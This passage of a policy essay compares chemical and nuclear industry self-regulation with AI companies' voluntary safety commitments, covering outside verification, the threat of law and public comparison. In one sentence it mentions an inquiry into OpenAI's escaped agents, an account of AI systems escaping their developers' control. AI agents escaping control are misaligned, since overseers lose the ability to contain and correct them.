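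This comparison may have missed some of Responsible Care's benefits. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the reductions sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined. They also measured only routine pollution, so they could have missed improvements in emergency planning or worker safety.

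Their explanation for the failure also applies to AI. A company with a poor record can join a programme to look better, and one that nobody inspects can adopt the paperwork without doing the work it describes. Membership makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, it also lets a company argue that it followed accepted practice, which is close to how legal endogeneity begins.

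The industry later changed Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research, in which it pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence suggests that outside measurement can improve a voluntary scheme.

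### Where self-regulation worked

The American nuclear industry had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox discuss a study of the institute by Joseph Rees, who concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had a federal regulator behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

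There is also good evidence from companies that police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to doing this had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, on average. Regulators also inspected them less, which freed inspectors for other sites. The effect was strong among facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of it among those with a history of violations.

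Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act kept their self-regulation commitments. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through, and the researchers concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

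The finding on threats is compatible with the usual advice that governments should threaten to legislate, although the two seem to conflict. A plant manager who signs a pledge to end a dispute with the regulator may lose interest once the dispute is over, while one who expects an inspector every year has a lasting reason to keep a promise. This evidence suggests that a government would gain more from regularly inspecting every large AI developer than from pressing a few of them to sign commitments.

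### How far this carries over to AI

Factory emissions are measured in pounds, and the law requires large plants to report them. AI has no similar measure. A model may misbehave only rarely, companies test their models in different ways, and developers can often decide for themselves what to publish. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A finding that AI companies kept or broke their promises would therefore be weaker than the same finding about chemical plants.

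AI has few frontier developers, which makes it more like nuclear power than chemicals. But regulation had limited competition between nuclear operators, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete hard, and the retreat from pause pledges suggests that competition affects whether they keep their commitments. The evidence on past records is also hard to apply to AI, because most developers are too young to have a long compliance history that regulators could use to decide whom to trust.

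### Outside checks, the threat of law and public comparison

Several researchers have looked for features that successful schemes share. In the Tuck School of Business article, King lists pressure from governments or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, which draws on the database of 634 AI programmes, lists credible indirect enforcement and a perception that the rules are legitimate.

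Indirect enforcement means that someone other than the government penalises those who ignore a rule. *Soft law 2.0* points out that insurers, research funders and academic journals can all do this by refusing to deal with anyone who does not comply. This has hardly begun in AI. Japan's government dropped even the modest incentives it had planned for its code on training data.

Outside checks on AI developers mostly happen on the developers' terms, as in the inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove a company had kept them. They also want each company to publish a report within about six months on what it did for each commitment and what it would have done anyway.

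The threat of law helps regulators, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff inside companies can also use it to persuade product teams. But companies can still drop some promises when a law is in place, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

Public comparison requires the fewest resources of the three and has already produced information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time for the winter 2025 edition of the safety index. Five did so again in 2026, and their answers covered subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing policies and how they use models internally.

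Comparing companies has less effect on those that do not mind ranking last. It also depends on information that every company must disclose. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members because US law required plants to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined.
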